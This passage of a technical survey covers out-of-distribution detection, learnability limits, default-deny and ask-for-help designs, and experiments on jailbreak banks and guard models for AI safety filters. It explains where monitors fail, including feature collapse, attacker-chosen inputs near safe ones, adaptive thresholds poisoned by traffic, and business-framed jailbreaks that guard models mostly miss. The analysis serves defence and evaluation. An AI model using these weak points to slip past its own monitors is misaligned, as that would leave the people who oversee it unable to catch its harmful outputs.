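where d is the number of dimensions. When the outer ball is twice as wide as the inner one, the risk is 50% on a line, 75% on a plane and 99.9% in ten dimensions. One set of image descriptions in their experiments had 3,780 dimensions. In so many dimensions, nearly all of the labelled region lies far from any example, even if the outer ball is only slightly larger than the inner one.

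A classifier can easily reduce this risk by accepting less. On the line, a rule that accepts only −1 to 1 has no open space risk, but it rejects about nine-tenths of the safe examples. Scheirer and colleagues therefore defined open-set recognition as finding the classifier f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f),

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets how much that error counts. Ordinary training minimises only the second term, usually with some extra condition to keep the boundary simple.

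Their own method, the 1-vs-set machine, starts from a linear classifier and adds a second boundary parallel to the first. Only inputs between the two boundaries get the label. To test it, they trained classifiers on photographs of one class and five others, then showed them images from 87 other classes. They measured success with the F-measure, which combines recall with the share of positive answers that are correct. They avoided accuracy because a classifier that finds only one of 100 dogs among 100,000 other pictures is still 99.9% accurate if it raises no false alarms. The 1-vs-set machine was significantly better than ordinary linear classifiers in all but one of the comparisons.

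The theory behind the slab is weaker than these results. Scheirer and colleagues gave the slab's open space risk as zero because its share of a ball's volume approaches zero as the ball grows. They divided by the volume of the whole ball, but their definition divides by the volume that gets the label. Most of that volume is far from the data, because a slab extends without limit in every direction along its boundaries. Geng and colleagues also conclude that the risk remains because the slab is unbounded. Removing the risk requires a labeled region that is bounded in every direction.

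### OpenMax and what its proof covers

Bendale and Boult brought this idea to deep networks, which usually end with a softmax function. If the network gives an input the raw scores v₁ to v_N for its N classes, the softmax turns them into probabilities:

P(class j) = exp(v_j) / [exp(v₁) + … + exp(v_N)].

The probabilities of the known classes always add up to 1, even when the input belongs to none of them. OpenMax changes the calculation to include an "unknown" class.

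The developer first trains the network as usual. For each class, the software then averages the score lists of the training examples that the network classified correctly. It measures how far each of those lists is from the average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard statistical model of extreme values, to the largest distances. The fitted distribution shows how far from the average a genuine member of the class can reasonably be.

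For a new input, OpenMax looks at the classes with the highest scores. If the input is unusually far from a class's average, OpenMax multiplies that class's score by a weight w below 1 and moves the rest to the unknown class:

new score of class i = wᵢ vᵢ,  score of "unknown" = Σ vᵢ(1 − wᵢ).

It applies the softmax formula to the N + 1 new scores. It rejects the input if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is too low.

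Suppose an image scores 8 for "baseball" and 2 for "shark". Softmax gives "baseball" a probability of 99.8%. If the image is so far from a typical baseball that w is 0.25, and the shark score stays the same, the new scores are 2 for baseball, 2 for shark and 6 for unknown, which gives "unknown" a probability of 96%. Bendale and Boult tested an artificial image built to make the network answer "baseball". Softmax gave that answer a probability of 1.00, and OpenMax gave it 0.00. For a real photograph of a baseball, both gave 0.94.

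The full test used 80,000 images: 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 from unseen classes and 15,000 artificial ones. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of them correctly than softmax with the best rejection threshold, and 9,847 more than the unmodified network. OpenMax's F-measure was 0.595, compared with 0.407 for the 1-vs-set machine.

Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax can limit open space risk. The farther an input is from a class's average, the more likely it is to be an outlier and the less likely it is to belong to the class. If a developer sets a minimum for a score that falls with distance in this way, only inputs within a certain distance can reach it, so the accepted region is bounded. On the line above, a score of exp(−|x|/10) with a minimum of exp(−1) accepts exactly the inputs from −10 to 10.

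The rest of the proof relies on theorems from an earlier paper, *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014). In it, Bendale and Boult showed that the argument also works for sums of such scores, and that some threshold reduces the risk to any chosen level, including zero. They added that a classifier with the zero-risk threshold may recognise little or nothing beyond its training examples.

They also warned that some algorithms that can reject inputs don't limit open space risk. One example is a softmax over distances that gives each class centre a weight of exp(−distance/2). On the line, the centre of the safe examples is 0 and the centre of the attacks is 25. An input at −100 is 100 units from the safe centre and 125 from the attack centre, so the softmax gives it a probability above 99.99% of being safe. Moving further in the negative direction doesn't lower this probability, so no threshold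 on it can bound the accepted region.

OpenMax's designers expected it to miss altered images that make a network confuse two similar classes, such as hammerhead and great white sharks, because the score lists are too alike. Geng and colleagues cite later work in which attacks aimed directly at a network's internal representation succeeded as often against OpenMax as against softmax. The proof doesn't rule out such attacks, because it measures distance between lists of scores inside the network, not between images.

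### Four scores for unfamiliarity

Most detectors calculate a single number for how unfamiliar an input is. Four scores are common.

**Softmax confidence** is the highest probability the softmax gives to any class, and a low value is treated as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. It needs no extra training, but it mainly shows whether the known classes are hard to tell apart for this input. On the line, an input at 15 gets low confidence because it lies between safe examples and attacks, which makes it ambiguous. An input at −80 is unfamiliar, but confidence can still be very high because the input is unambiguous.

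**Perplexity** comes from a language model's predictions. For a text of T words,

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln p(wₜ | earlier words)],

where p(wₜ | earlier words) is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives every word a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Changing ten words out of 1,000 to one-in-a-thousand surprises raises it only to 2.13. (Real models work with tokens, which are often parts of words.)

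**Mahalanobis distance** is the measure that Feng and colleagues applied to a network's activations. With several known classes, the usual version squares the distance to each class and keeps the smallest result:

D(z) = min over k of (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

Here z is the list of activations and μₖ is the average for class k. The method assumes that every class has the same covariance Σ. Suppose two activations vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 10. A shift of 5 in the first adds 25 to D, and the same shift in the second adds only 0.25.

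**Ensemble disagreement** requires several networks trained on the same task, usually from different random starting points. If five guard models put the probability of harm at 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%, their average is 50% and the standard deviation is 36 percentage points. If all five answer 50%, the average is the same but the standard deviation is zero. The spread in the first case suggests that the training data didn't settle the question, while agreement on 50% suggests that the case is ambiguous. Each extra network adds computation, which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, consider a serious obstacle for systems that must respond in real time. Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the networks make.

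None of these scores comes with a threshold. According to Geng and colleagues, developers usually choose one using known classes, which provide little information about how unknown inputs will score.

### Whether a good classifier is enough

Vaze and colleagues questioned whether open-set recognition needs special methods. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen unknown input as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen known one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across the standard image tests, AUROC correlated with accuracy on known classes at 0.95.

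Longer training and other standard techniques then improved the ordinary classifier. On one of the hardest tests, the AUROC of plain softmax confidence rose from 0.577 to 0.827, above the 0.793 reported for the best specialised method. Using the highest raw score, or logit, instead of the highest probability gave 0.830. Similar training improvements brought a leading specialised method to 0.825. Much of the apparent progress in the field had therefore come from better classifiers.

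This is strong evidence against assuming that a method will do better in practice because it bounds open space risk. But the result concerns averages over unseen classes of natural images, and even there the detectors made many mistakes. With a well-trained bird species classifier, AUROC was 0.883 for unseen species that differed clearly from the known ones and 0.793 for similar ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the problem with similar classes the "familiarity trap", because classifiers tend to confuse the new class with a known one at high confidence. An average can also hide poor performance on particular classes. *GHOST* (2025) found that open-set performance varied dramatically from one known class to another.

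The artificial baseball image shows why the bound can still matter. An ordinary classifier may do well on photographs of unseen objects and still assign complete confidence to an image built to exploit it. Vaze and colleagues sampled unknown inputs without searching for the detector's mistakes. Attackers do search for them, so a high AUROC on such a sample is weaker reassurance for a safety filter than for a system that sorts holiday photographs.

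### Missing familiar features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that raw scores work because a new object activates fewer of the features a network has learned for recognising its training classes, so all the class scores are low. By this account, the detector responds to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones.

In a network trained on six classes of small photographs, images from those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images from four unseen classes strongly activated only about six. Another experiment blurred the main object in pictures from known classes. If detection depends on familiar features, hiding a known object should make it look new. Consistent with this, the AUROC for telling known from unseen classes fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

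Their hypothesis also predicted that the highest raw score would do better than Mahalanobis distance, because the raw score uses only the features that matter for each class. On the six-class test, the raw score had an AUROC of 0.883 and the distance had an AUROC of 0.597. On another set of images, the distance scored 0.454, slightly worse than guessing. These results are for image classifiers, and the ranking may differ for monitors built on language models.

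A detector of this kind misses a new object when the picture also contains a familiar one, because the familiar object activates all the expected features. A monitor could similarly miss one harmful step of an unknown kind in a long, otherwise ordinary conversation. Dietterich and Guyer suggest examining each object in a picture separately, and a monitor could score each step of a conversation in the same way.

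They also doubt that ensembles will help much, since networks that learn similar features will miss the same things. More varied training data helped more in their experiments. Training a ten-class network on another 80 classes raised its AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the detector still used only the scores for the original ten.

Dietterich and Guyer think this limitation may be unavoidable for features learned without examples of the new classes, and compare it to how kittens raised seeing only vertical lines were later almost blind to horizontal ones. Two later papers suggest that the limitation is partly avoidable, although their methods can't recover a difference that the network has completely discarded. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) treats whatever the familiar features fail to explain as a sign of something new, and reports fewer missed anomalies. In *COSTARR* (2025),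 Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues argue that networks compute some features that could expose unknown inputs, but that training suppresses these features by giving them small weights. Their detector uses the features from before and after this suppression, and it significantly outperformed earlier methods.

### When a network maps new inputs onto old ones

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives an unfamiliar input almost the same features as a familiar one. A detector that uses those features can't tell the two apart.

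Suppose each input now has two coordinates, x and y, both between −100 and 100. The safe examples fill the square where both lie between −10 and 10. The known attacks have x between 20 and 30 and y between −10 and 10. Since x alone separates the two groups, a network can classify every training example correctly without using y. If it does, a developer who looks only at the network's features will accept any input with x between −10 and 10, whatever its y, and calculate an open space risk of zero.

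This rule accepts a strip 20 units wide and 200 units long in the original input space, an area of 4,000. The safe examples fill 400 of those square units, so the open space risk is 90%. An input at (0, 90) is far from every example, but the rule accepts it because its feature value is 0, the middle of the safe range.

Bendale and Boult proved that a bound on features can also hold for inputs if the features are a linear transformation of the inputs, as they are here. But their theorem counts a feature value as open space if any unfamiliar input maps to it. The developer's calculation was wrong by that standard, because unfamiliar inputs map to every value in the accepted range. Checking this for a deep network would require knowing which feature values all the untried inputs map to.

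Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed that collapse can ruin a detector without affecting accuracy. They studied networks combined with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data. They found that the usual training objective encourages collapse, because part of it rewards the network for making the features of different inputs more alike. One such model classified 93.6% of animal and vehicle pictures correctly, but its AUROC for telling them from photographs of house numbers was 0.498, no better than chance. A version designed to prevent collapse reached 0.959, with an accuracy of 95.7%. The two versions also had different network designs, so preventing collapse may not explain all of the improvement. The AUROC of a second method improved less, from 0.876 to 0.958.

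The remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances. Formally, for any two inputs a and b, the distance between their features must satisfy

K_L · d(a, b) ≤ distance between features ≤ K_U · d(a, b),

where d is the distance between the inputs and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in an input from causing huge changes in its features. The network that ignores y breaks the lower limit, since (0, 0) and (0, 90) are 90 units apart but have identical features. In practice, developers approximate the two limits by restricting the network's weights and giving it connections that pass information around some of its layers, or by adding a penalty during training.

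All of this depends on a sensible distance d between inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that such a distance can be difficult to choose for data with many dimensions. For chatbot prompts, counting the words that differ is easy but not very useful, because changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, and rewriting the whole request can leave its meaning the same.

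## What can be proved about refusing the unknown

Better features and distance measures make detectors more accurate, but some obstacles remain whatever the method. Learning theorists have proved that, in general, no algorithm can learn to recognise unknown inputs from familiar examples alone. Stronger guarantees exist for rules that accept only what someone has approved instead of trying to recognise the unknown, but these rules refuse or delay some harmless requests.

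### What counts as learning to detect the unknown

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, gave the question a precise form. A learner receives n familiar examples and produces a rule h that accepts or rejects inputs. In use, a share α of the inputs is unknown. The learner has no examples of these and doesn't know α. If every mistake counts equally, the rule's risk, or average error, is

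R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h),

where R_in is the share of familiar inputs that the rule rejects and R_out is the share of unknown inputs that it accepts. (The full version also requires the rule to sort familiar inputs into classes.)

Detection is learnable if some algorithm's risk gets ever closer, as the number of training examples n grows, to the lowest risk achievable by any rule the detector's design can express. The algorithm must approach this minimum at a rate that holds for every pairing of familiar and unknown inputs under consideration. If the best expressible rule errs on 5% of inputs, the algorithm only has to approach a 5% error rate.

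Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable only if, for every α,

min R(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h).

The condition requires the single rule on the left-hand side to handle both familiar and unknown inputs as well as the two rules on the right, where one can specialise in familiar inputs and the other in unknown ones.

Overlap breaks this condition. Suppose each input is a single number, with safe inputs spread evenly from −10 to 10 and unknown attacks from 0 to 20. Accepting everything makes no mistakes on safe inputs, and rejecting everything makes none on attacks, so the right-hand side is zero. But no single rule has zero risk, because the groups overlap between 0 and 10. If 10% of inputs are attacks, the best rule accepts everything up to 10 and errs on 5% of inputs. If 90% are attacks, the best rule accepts only inputs below 0 and also errs on 5%. The safe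 training examples look the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell which rule to use, however many examples it has, and the wrong rule errs on 45% of inputs.

If unknown inputs can be anything, detection is unlearnable for any design that can express at least two different rules for accepting and rejecting inputs. Fang and colleagues proved similar results for AUROC, so the problem remains even if the developer leaves the threshold open.

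### Attacks that fit between the examples

Detection can be unlearnable even if safe and unknown inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this, under mild further conditions, for designs with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension means an algorithm can learn from examples of both kinds of input, but it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm can learn from examples of only one kind.

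*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a simple set of rules to show why safe examples alone can be too little to learn what to refuse. Each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. If all attacks use the excluded number, a single example of an attack reveals the rule, but any finite number of safe examples leaves infinitely many candidates for the excluded number.

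A proof shows that even when known and unknown inputs don't overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) in every case, where α is the share of inputs that are unknown. If 10% of inputs are unknown, this limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of accepting everything.

An algorithm can learn a straight boundary from safe and harmful examples, but has no general guarantee of learning it from safe ones alone. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes detection as learning from positive examples only. It builds on a known theorem that an algorithm that may output any rule can learn this way exactly when the set of all overlaps between acceptable regions has finite VC dimension. In the plane, the regions on one side of a straight line have a VC dimension of 3, but their overlaps include polygons with any number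 of sides, whose VC dimension is infinite.

The cautious response is to accept an input only if every candidate rule that fits the safe examples would accept it. Ben-David and colleagues call the set of such inputs the closure. It never includes a harmful input, as long as the true rule is among the candidates. If the safe region is known to be a single interval and the examples are −8, 3 and 7, the closure runs from −8 to 7. But if the safe region is known to be every number except one, the closure contains only the examples already seen, so the detector rejects almost every new safe input.

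### Assumptions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri obtained more positive results by distinguishing two kinds of learnability. Under uniform learnability, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough for a given accuracy, whatever the inputs are like. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm finds a sufficiently accurate rule and stops after finitely many examples, but the number depends on the case and has no fixed limit.

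| Assumption about safe and unknown inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the safe region has a known maximum width |
| They never overlap, and the density of one group varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the safe region has a known maximum width |
| They never overlap, and the safe region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
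| As above, and safe inputs also have a continuous density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

When the gap τ is known, the algorithm accepts every input within τ of a safe example. It never accepts an unknown input, and it rejects fewer safe ones as examples accumulate. But covering all the safe inputs can take many examples. If they fill a cube with sides of length 20 and τ is 1, it takes at least 10 examples in one dimension and at least ten billion in ten dimensions.

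If the safe region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the algorithm can safely accept everything between known safe examples. This works badly if nearly all safe inputs lie on the edge of a circle, because a polygon drawn through any finite number of them misses nearly all the others.

A safety monitor could meet some of these assumptions. Developers can limit the width of the safe region by rescaling the network's activations to a fixed range. Smoothness is plausible for the activations of ordinary conversations, but not for the raw text, because many people send identical short messages. Smoothness is a poor assumption about attacks, because an attacker can send the same successful prompt repeatedly.

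Assuming a known gap is harder to justify. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that gaps often occur when new inputs differ in meaning or style, and in the features of a suitably trained network. But an attacker can look for inputs close to safe ones, and feature collapse can remove a gap that existed in the original inputs. Even the assumption that safe and unsafe inputs don't overlap can fail, because the same request for a patient's records might come from the patient's doctor or from an impostor. The monitor can separate the two only if it has information about who is asking.

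Fang and colleagues also found that detection without overlap becomes learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite and the design can express practically every possible rule. Chatbot prompts technically meet the first condition, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of the maximum length, too many for anyone to check. Checking every input is feasible for a tool that accepts only 60 different commands.

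Watching live traffic without labels doesn't solve the problem either. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that adjust their threshold to recent traffic. Suppose that 10% of the traffic is harmful and has the same scores as the most unusual 1% of familiar inputs. The scores would be exactly the same if none of the traffic were harmful and ordinary users had become more unusual. In both cases, 10.9% of inputs lie above the old threshold. To keep false flags to 1% in the harmless case, the detector can flag only about one in eleven of those inputs, so in the harmful case it catches at most 9% of attacks. Someone has to check some of the inputs to find out which case is real.

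### Default deny

Computer security specialists reached a similar conclusion about lists of threats long before these theorems. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, that it is hard to prove that a system prevents all unauthorised use, because someone must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. One of their design principles, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, known as default deny, the system permits only what someone has explicitly approved and refuses or escalates the rest.

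An allowlist guarantees that nothing outside the list happens. In open-set recognition terms, the label "permitted" has no open space risk if each entry on the list is exact. The system doesn't need to recognise attacks, but it must check every request, identify each one correctly and leave no way around the check. The approved items must also be harmless in every way people can use them.

The firewall designer Marcus Ranum argued for default deny in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). He called the alternative "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus package of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs installed on his computer. Listing the 30 was much easier than keeping up with the 200 to 700 new threats that analysts counted each month. A list of permitted programs blocks viruses that aren't on it, but it doesn't necessarily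 stop an attack that exploits a flaw in a permitted program.

Ranum also described an online banking project in which the client wanted to divert known attacks away from its website. He persuaded the client to instead divert everything that didn't match a complete list of correctly structured web addresses. He reported that the site held up well, but this is one consultant's account of a single site, with nothing to compare it to.

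Refusing everything that isn't on the list also blocks any harmless requests the list leaves out. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day and its list covers 99% of them, it refuses 10,000 a day. These mistakes are easy to notice because users whose legitimate requests fail have a reason to complain. But Saltzer and Schroeder warned that normal use doesn't reveal flaws that allow improper access, because ordinary users rarely try to exploit them.

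### Closing only part of the world

A partial closed world applies Reiter's rule only where someone has checked that the record is complete. Let C be the set of cases covered by that check and L the list of known harms. For an input x, the rule gives three results:

- if x is in L, it is harmful;
- if x is in C but not in L, it is safe;
- if x is in neither, its status is unknown.

If a program lists everything in a folder, the list proves that a file missing from it isn't in that folder, but not whether the file is in another one. Similarly, a developer who wrote a calendar tool with eight commands can examine all eight and list every harmful one, but can't do the same for the web pages that an assistant might read.

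The rule guarantees that every "safe" verdict rests on a completeness check. That guarantee is only as reliable as the check, and it can expire. If an update adds a ninth command to the calendar tool, the developer has to treat that part of the world as open again until someone has examined the new command. The rule also leaves everything outside C undecided. Refusing all of it turns the rule back into default deny, and allowing all of it restores the full closed-world assumption.

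### A third verdict

Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, included asking as a third option in SafeWebWorld, a benchmark for models that predict what will happen when an AI agent acts on a website. Each test case contains the user's goal, a policy, a description of the page and a proposed action. The correct verdict is "execute" if the policy permits the action, "block" if the policy prohibits it, and "ask" if someone first has to clarify who authorised the action, what the user intended or how far the permission extends.

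Hu and colleagues scored "ask" separately because, when a model should ask, blocking the action takes a decision away from the user and executing it goes beyond what the user has clearly authorised. One model, WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B, wrongly executed only 0.08% of unsafe actions, about two of the 2,400 in the test, and correctly blocked 99.9% of prohibited ones. It would have looked excellent on a test that counted only unsafe executions, but it didn't recognise a single case in which it should have asked.

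If a system asks a person about every undecided action, none of those actions goes ahead without approval. This assumes that the system can tell which actions are undecided and that the person understands the question. In SafeWebWorld, a written policy determines when a model should ask, so a good score there wouldn't show that the model also asks about unfamiliar kinds of harm.

Sending questions to human reviewers instead of refusing them outright adds delay and human work. If reviewers spent one minute on each of 10,000 questions a day, they would need about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. An operator could reduce the work by letting the system reuse earlier answers, but then the system has to judge which new cases are similar enough to earlier ones.

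### Agents that learn when to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied this problem for an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Learning by trial and error is no use when a mistake is irreparable, because any untried action might be disastrous. They therefore assumed that the mentor's advice remains nearly as good in similar situations:

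|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance between s and s′.

Here μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation s, π(s) is the mentor's action in s, and L is a constant. If L is 0.01 and two situations are 2 units apart, taking the mentor's action from one situation in the other changes the risk of catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Such an agent can avoid this if the mentor's behaviour also follows a pattern simple enough for standard algorithms to learn.

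Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that also pursue rewards. Their algorithm first proposes an action. It then finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action, and asks for help if the distance is above a threshold. Over T steps in n dimensions, the share of steps on which it asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor both shrink roughly in proportion to

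T^(−1/(2n + 2)).

For a million steps, this is about 3% in one dimension, 53% in ten and 93% in a hundred. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show a trend and don't predict how often a real agent would ask. The trend is discouraging for agents whose situations take many numbers to describe. The algorithm also needs a reliable way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which Plaut and colleagues admit is "far from trivial".

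*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that needs no distance measure. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of how the world works and updates them by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It passes the decision to a mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, and may also do so when the mentor seems likely to achieve more. Some reward models use a related form of pessimism and lower a score when that score is uncertain.

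Let E be any kind of event that has never happened, including a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E × w),

the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor chooses the action. Here w is the initial probability of the true model. The proof adds a copy of that model in which everything is the same until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. The number c_E is the initial probability of this copy divided by w.

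Until E happens, the true model and the copy make identical predictions, so no evidence can make the copy less probable relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. This is nearly the opposite of the closed-world assumption, because the agent treats an event missing from the record as a possible disaster.

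The required pessimism can be extreme. If w and c_E are both 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 99.999999%. The theorem also assumes that the true model is among those considered and that a program could check, within certain limits on time and memory, whether E has happened. Ruling out a catastrophe altogether also requires that the mentor not cause it.

The theorem applies to harmless events as well as harmful ones, so the agent also tends to avoid harmless things that nobody has done before. Cohen and Hutter proved that requests for help eventually become rare and that the agent's performance at least matches the mentor's, but they gave no limit on how long this takes. The agent cannot be computed in practice unless the set of models is very simple.

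### Listing actions when conversations can't be listed

General-purpose assistants seem badly suited to default deny, because they have no short list of approved uses. People ask the same assistant about tax rules, poems and broken washing machines. Executives raised a similar objection with Ranum, saying their networks were too complicated for anyone to list every program. He replied that they ought to know what their technology was doing. That is reasonable advice for a company's network, but nobody can know in advance what millions of people will ask a chatbot.

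Developers can still list what an assistant is able to do. Suppose an email assistant has five commands, which it can use on four folders and with three groups of recipients. That makes 60 combinations, few enough for a person to review individually. Users can phrase requests however they like, but no wording will make the assistant run a command it doesn't have. However, it also can't do harmless tasks that need other commands.

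Refusing every command that isn't on an approved list protects against unapproved actions, but not against harmful text in an answer. An approved command can also do damage. For example, an assistant with permission to email customers could send them false information. The list may therefore need limits on amounts, recipients or purposes, and each limit makes it longer. The assistant must also be unable to change the list. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this with a user called O'Hara who wants to read file X. To find out whether he can, one has to check whether he has access, whether he can change who has access, and whether he can change who is allowed to make that change.

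Combinations of permitted actions are harder to control. An assistant that may read confidential files and may also send email can leak a secret using only approved commands. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early system, ADEPT, that dealt with part of this problem by giving every new file the highest secrecy level of any data used to create it. An email assistant could follow the same rule and refuse to send outsiders anything based on a confidential file. It would also refuse to send a harmless meeting time from one.

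## Experiments on attack collections and the guard models trained on them

Nobody can list every harmless conversation, so developers of general-purpose assistants mostly collect attacks instead. They use the collections to test models, recognise repeated attacks and train guard models. In experiments, the collections protect well against attacks like the ones they contain. Protection against other attacks varies much more, and depends partly on whether the developer collected attack wordings or descriptions of harm.

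### Attack success rates

Developers who use a bank as a fixed test usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer from the model. Many of the attempts are jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

The attack success rate depends heavily on how the bank was built. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured it for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its usual safety training and no extra filter. The rate was about 14% on a random sample of prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system for prize money. It was 86% on a set of generated jailbreaks, which were run against a slightly newer version of the model.

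The scoring rules also differed, but the choice of prompts probably explains most of the gap. The prize hunters had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filter, so even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. For the generated set, the researchers threw out any prompt that failed against a model with no safety training. Neither figure is the model's true failure rate, and readers can't interpret either one without knowing how the bank was made.

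### Matching prompts against stored attacks

Matching prompts against a bank of known attacks works best when the attacks reuse a fixed text. Chang and colleagues' GuardrailAgent detected every attack in several template-based families, but between 70% and 91% in two families where another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, depending on the family and the target model. A similarity measure can match prompts made from one template because they mean nearly the same thing even when they look different, while the rewritten prompts vary more in meaning.

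An attacker could reword a stored prompt to avoid a match. Chang and colleagues tested this by swapping in synonyms. More prompts got past the similarity check, but overall detection rose, apparently because the second tool, which compares prompts with summaries of known strategies, caught them. The summaries cover only strategies that somebody has written about, though.

The system flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, flagged 0.1% but missed many more attacks. The system also took about seven seconds to check each prompt.

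The feedback loop can learn only from attacks that the response check catches. The prompt check missed 13.7% of the attacks that produced an unsafe answer, and the response check caught only 15.9% of those misses. Out of 1,000 attacks that produce an unsafe answer, 137 get past the prompt check. The response check catches 22 of these, and the other 115 reach the user and are not recorded in the bank. An operator who counted only the recorded misses would think the prompt check had missed 22 attacks instead of 137.

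### Guard models on public and new prompts

Guard models are supposed to do better than matchers on new attacks, because they learn general features from their training examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections, and Young created the other 145 for the study.

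Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that benchmark scores may be misleading, possibly because developers had trained their models on the public prompts (contamination).

The two sets of prompts also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which make up about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that labeled every prompt safe would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 30 points that has nothing to do with memory. Young's figures can be used to calculate the detection rate for harmful prompts separately. The ranges below allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts.

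| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts detected, public | Harmful prompts detected, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

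The three best guard models still lose about half or more of their detection ability. LlamaGuard-3-8B, whose accuracy fell by 26 points, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B seem to have detected harmful prompts at about the same rate in both sets.

Young recommends choosing guard models whose accuracy drops least from public prompts to new ones, but a small drop can simply mean that a model does poorly on both. This criterion would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B over Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, although the two differ by only four correct answers out of 145 on the new prompts and the 8B model is almost 29 points better on the public ones.

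The new prompts also use different framing. Many present a harmful request as ordinary corporate work or research, while a typical prompt from JailbreakBench, one of the public collections, openly asks for something harmful. The guard models' average error rate was 96.8% on the 28 business-framed prompts and between 8.9% and 27.8% on the JailbreakBench categories. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, so they may be harder than a random new attack. Some of the business requests could also come from honest employees, although the people who labelled the prompts agreed closely.

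The guard models let through about 46% of one large collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2022 and 2023, so being public doesn't make a prompt easy to detect. If memorised prompts fully explained the results, this figure should be much lower, unless developers had trained on some public collections and not others. Young accepts that contamination is unproven. Testing that explanation requires controlling the training data, as Feng and colleagues did when they deliberately left out certain failures.

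With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points. Qwen3Guard-8B's drop is far larger than that, but the margin is wide enough to make the ranking on new prompts unreliable. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B also varied with the wording of the instructions, from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven templates.

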